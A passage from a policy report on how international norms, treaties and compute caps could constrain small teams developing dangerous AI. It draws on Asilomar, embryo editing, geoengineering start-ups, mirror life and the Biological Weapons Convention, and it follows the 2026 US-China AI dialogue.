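Non-proliferation is more plausible if it aims only to contain a few abilities that only closed models have. A developer can protect those models' weights while they are still secret, and a government can forbid their publication without restricting the thousands of weaker models already in use. But even this requires every developer that reaches the same level to keep its weights secret. The American government cannot ensure that by regulating American companies, and China's draft export ban would not bind an American company that chose to publish.

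## International norms and treaties

A country can enforce its laws only on people its courts and suppliers can reach, and a small team can choose where to work. Scientists and governments have therefore tried to agree internationally on what nobody should do. A few of these agreements are treaties, which bind the states that join them, but most are norms, which no inspector or court enforces.

### How a norm reaches a small team

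Nobody has to enforce a norm that the members of a team share. If they don't share it, it constrains them only through the funders, investors, employers, journals and colleagues whose money or cooperation they want. Colleagues can also report the team to a regulator or journalist.

Funders and investors decide whether to support a project before the work begins, so they can prevent it. Journal editors see only the finished paper. Colleagues may learn of a project at any stage but tell nobody, as in the He Jiankui affair.

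The hypothetical five-person company wants no grants and publishes no papers, so a norm would affect it mainly through its investors, clients and staff. If the founders paid for the chips themselves and used the model in secret, the norm would affect the company only if those five people felt bound by it.

### Asilomar

By 1974, biologists could join DNA from different species, and some worried that an altered bacterium might spread cancer or resist antibiotics. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Nobody appears to have broken the pause before February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its risk.

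Compliance with the norm was voluntary for less than two years. In June 1976, the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations, and its grant holders had to follow them. Some violations still occurred. Researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. But losing a grant was a serious penalty. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with genetically altered cells, without his university's approval. Although he did this abroad, the NIH funded his research in the United States, and it withdrew some of that funding.

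Bills to extend the guidelines to privately funded companies failed in Congress, but most companies apparently followed the guidelines anyway, partly to avoid stricter laws. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city, including privately funded ones.

Asilomar, which people often recommend as a model for AI, took place in unusually favourable circumstances. Few people had the skills to do the research, many of them knew each other, and most worked at institutions that relied on public grants. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda, so the meeting is poor evidence about how to restrain people who intend harm.

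### Embryo editing since 2018

Berg also joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, perhaps for five years, in *Nature* in March 2019. The organisers of an international summit in London in 2023 concluded that the practice "remains unacceptable at this time". In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly allowed it.

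Some investors have backed embryo editing despite the norm against it. In late 2025, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington announced that his San Francisco company, Preventive, had raised about $30 million. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. At least two other American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were pursuing similar goals. The norm therefore did not prevent Preventive from raising about as much money as this report's definition of a small team allows.

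The norm may still have influenced what these companies do. Preventive has said it will study safety first and proceed to a pregnancy only if the research supports it. The companies can argue that this is what the summits asked for. Critics reply that investors will eventually want a product. Statements that editing is unacceptable "at this time" leave room for both views, much as the phrase "might be permitted" left room for Dr He's.

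The law is a firmer barrier in the United States. Since 2015, Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials that would create gene-edited babies. But companies can look to other countries, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that one company, Preventive, had considered the United Arab Emirates.

### Ocean fertilisation and balloon releases

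Adding iron to some parts of the ocean makes plankton grow, and the plankton absorb carbon dioxide. In 2007, the American businessman Russ George planned to do this near the Galápagos Islands through the company Planktos. Environmental groups and several governments objected, investors stayed away, and Planktos gave up in 2008.

George then found a backer who did not share these objections. The village of Old Massett, on the Canadian islands of Haida Gwaii, put about $2.5 million into a project that was supposed to revive salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. In July 2012, the team spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific from a hired boat.

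International rules on ocean fertilisation were unclear. In 2008, the members of the treaties on dumping waste at sea had resolved that it should be allowed only for legitimate research, but the resolution was not binding and the team said it was doing research. The public learned of the project three months after the iron went into the water. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in March 2013, but nobody appears to have faced charges. The treaty members agreed a binding amendment later that year, which has apparently still not taken effect because too few countries have accepted it.

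Make Sunsets, an American start-up, needed even less help. In April 2022, its co-founder Luke Iseman released two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. The gas forms particles in the upper atmosphere that reflect sunlight, but these amounts were too small to change the climate. In January 2023, the Mexican government said it would ban such experiments. The company moved its launches to Nevada, where federal law required it only to report them. It had raised about $750,000 from investors and sold "cooling credits" to the public. The Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from the company in April 2025, and Florida banned such releases that year.

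Meanwhile, public disapproval had stopped a much more careful project at Harvard, where researchers had spent years planning to release a small amount of reflective material and measure its effects. In 2021, they called off a flight in Sweden that would only have tested their equipment, after representatives of the Indigenous Saami people and environmental groups objected. They abandoned the experiment in 2024. Harvard had an advisory committee and a reputation to protect, and Make Sunsets had neither. A norm enforced by reputation can therefore stop the people most likely to take precautions without stopping those who take fewer.

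### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one. For example, all known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that it might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and have few natural predators. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it.

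Some of the scientists who wrote the paper had wanted to build mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and gave up that line of research. Scientists discussed which research to restrict at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Restrictions are difficult to design because some of the techniques used to make mirror-image proteins could also bring a mirror bacterium closer. These proteins are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, so a ban on making them would stop valuable work.

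This is probably the most promising of the four cases. The norm came before anyone had the ability to break it, and a team would still need rare skills and many years of funding to get around it. That also means the norm has not really been tested. In AI, by contrast, teams can already download models that attack weakly defended networks.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A treaty can turn a norm into a legal duty, but the duty usually falls on states. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Nearly 190 countries have joined. Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent such activity on its territory, including by private groups. A small team is therefore bound by national criminal law, which may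 be strict in some countries and barely exist in others.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, whether or not it has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, to pass laws banning non-state groups from making or possessing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. On paper, the rule therefore applies to small teams almost everywhere. It covers a pathogen designed with AI, because the convention applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", though it does not cover the AI model used to design the pathogen.

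The convention has no system for checking whether members comply, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme for almost two decades after the convention took effect. Negotiators spent years drafting a verification system, but the United States rejected the text in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The convention's support unit has only a handful of staff, while the organisation that inspects chemical facilities under a separate treaty has about 500.

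Inspectors would probably have found few small teams, because they mostly visit sites that governments declare. Japan had joined the convention years earlier, but Aum Shinrikyo would not have declared its laboratory. The bigger problem in constraining small teams is that nobody regularly checks whether each country enforces its own law. A government can pass a law and remain a member in good standing without training anyone to investigate violations.

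### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes to address this weakness by making trade depend on enforcement. An International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's own regulator would supervise its developers, and the organisation would check that the regulator met agreed minimum standards. The model comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well states oversee safety.

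Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export AI chips to them. A country might have to write these penalties into its own law to keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that members would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas treaty members usually have to act together to punish an offender, and each is tempted to leave it to the others.

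Trade restrictions on an uncertified country would reduce a small team's sales and its access to chips. A five-person company, for example, would lose its foreign clients. But a team that gave away its weights or used its model in an attack would have no sales to lose. Importers would also struggle to tell whether a product contained code written by an uncertified model. The restrictions would affect the team's government more strongly, giving it a reason to supervise developers so that its other industries could keep trading.

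But even a certified country might ignore small teams, because the plan concentrates on frontier AI, meaning general models capable enough to threaten public safety. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import advanced chips, and its plan could miss small teams for the same reason. It expects international governance to focus on the five to ten biggest companies, and acknowledges that the case for its plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made concentrated computing less important.

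### A treaty with low compute limits

Some researchers want compute limits low enough to cover small teams. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A more detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) is likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

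| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| The five-person company's fine-tuning | 5 × 10^22 | Approval needed, if fine-tuning counts as training |
| The 100-chip run | 3 × 10^23 | Approval needed |
| Largest version of ESM3 | About 10^24 | At the limit, unless an exemption for narrow models applies |

The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The company's 64 rented chips would therefore have to be in a monitored data centre, where inspectors could discover what the company was training.

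The two limits leave a gap. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about 18 days. A team could legally own these chips, exceed 10^22 operations without the required approval, and finish the company's entire project in 12 weeks with no inspector on site. The gap would also widen as algorithms improved. In 90 days, 16 chips perform about 5 × 10^22 operations, a twentieth of the amount at which the ban begins. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a 90-day run on those chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP models in less than three years.

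Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, so they would also restrict research on better AI algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could monitor it through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They accept that the plan would give up some benefits of AI and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who worries only about misuse by small teams would find these drawbacks much harder to justify.

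Inspectors would also need equipment that does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Meters built into chips, for instance, could take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Power use and infrared images can reveal a large data centre, but a few servers in an office would not stand out.

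The coalition would first impose export controls on chips against countries that refused to join, then sanctions. If these failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. A small team in such a country would find it harder to get new chips, but it could keep the ones it had, and the coalition would have to discover the team before acting against it. The plan also focuses on preventing new training. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a model that can cause catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well, which would be more intrusive.

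No government has adopted anything like this plan, and its authors say the political will is missing.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China would have to lead such a treaty. So far, they have agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, which Trump and Xi decided on when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described one aim as "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". This is one of the few official statements about the talks that directly concern groups outside government.

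Trump and Xi formally established the US-China AI dialogue in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the next exchange would take place by November and the countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

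An incident channel between the US and China is useful only if their governments hear about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country was a likely trigger for the channel. A reporting requirement limited to major companies would miss a break-in by a small team's agent. Governments could partly fix this by also asking victims of break-ins, such as Hugging Face in July, to report them.

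Progress since September has been modest. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how it would work.

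The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. A binding treaty looks unlikely soon. VOA reports that in the same week, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's earlier article, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

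The dialogue places no duty on small teams in either country or anywhere else. It could help indirectly if one government warned the other about a dangerous group, or if both pressed a third country to act. As of late November 2026, neither government appears to have published a procedure for doing this.

### Whether norms bind only those who care

A norm can hinder a team that rejects it by making money and skilled staff harder to find. Planktos failed partly because other people cared about the norm, and Adamala's decision took an unusually well-qualified person out of the effort to build a mirror cell. Sceptics say that a norm restrains only people who already agree with it, and Make Sunsets supports this view, since its founders knew that many scientists disapproved and carried on.

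How much such a norm helps depends on how many investors the team can approach. Suppose a team asks 20 investors, each of whom independently has a 10% chance of agreeing. The team has an 88% chance of finding at least one backer. If a norm lowers each investor's chance to 1%, the team's chance falls to 18%. This is a large reduction, and it requires no inspectors, but one enthusiast with enough money can still fund the team, as Old Massett did for George. Investors also influence each other, so a famous backer may weaken the norm for everyone else.

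Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme suggests that skill may be harder to replace than money. The strong taboo against biological weapons may be one reason why few capable scientists join groups like Aum, though nobody can measure how many it has kept away. The effect would be weaker for a team altering an open-weight model, because many more people can do that work and most of it resembles an ordinary software job.

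AI developers also have a weaker norm to enforce. Biologists broadly agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, whereas more than 70 companies signed the July 2026 letter defending open weights. An investor who turned down the five-person company today could not point to a widely accepted rule that it had broken. Developers could probably agree on a narrower norm, such as that nobody should publish a model trained to break into networks until the makers of the affected software have had time to fix the flaws it finds. Security researchers already follow a similar custom with flaws they discover themselves, and investors and clients could ask a small team to follow the norm before paying it.
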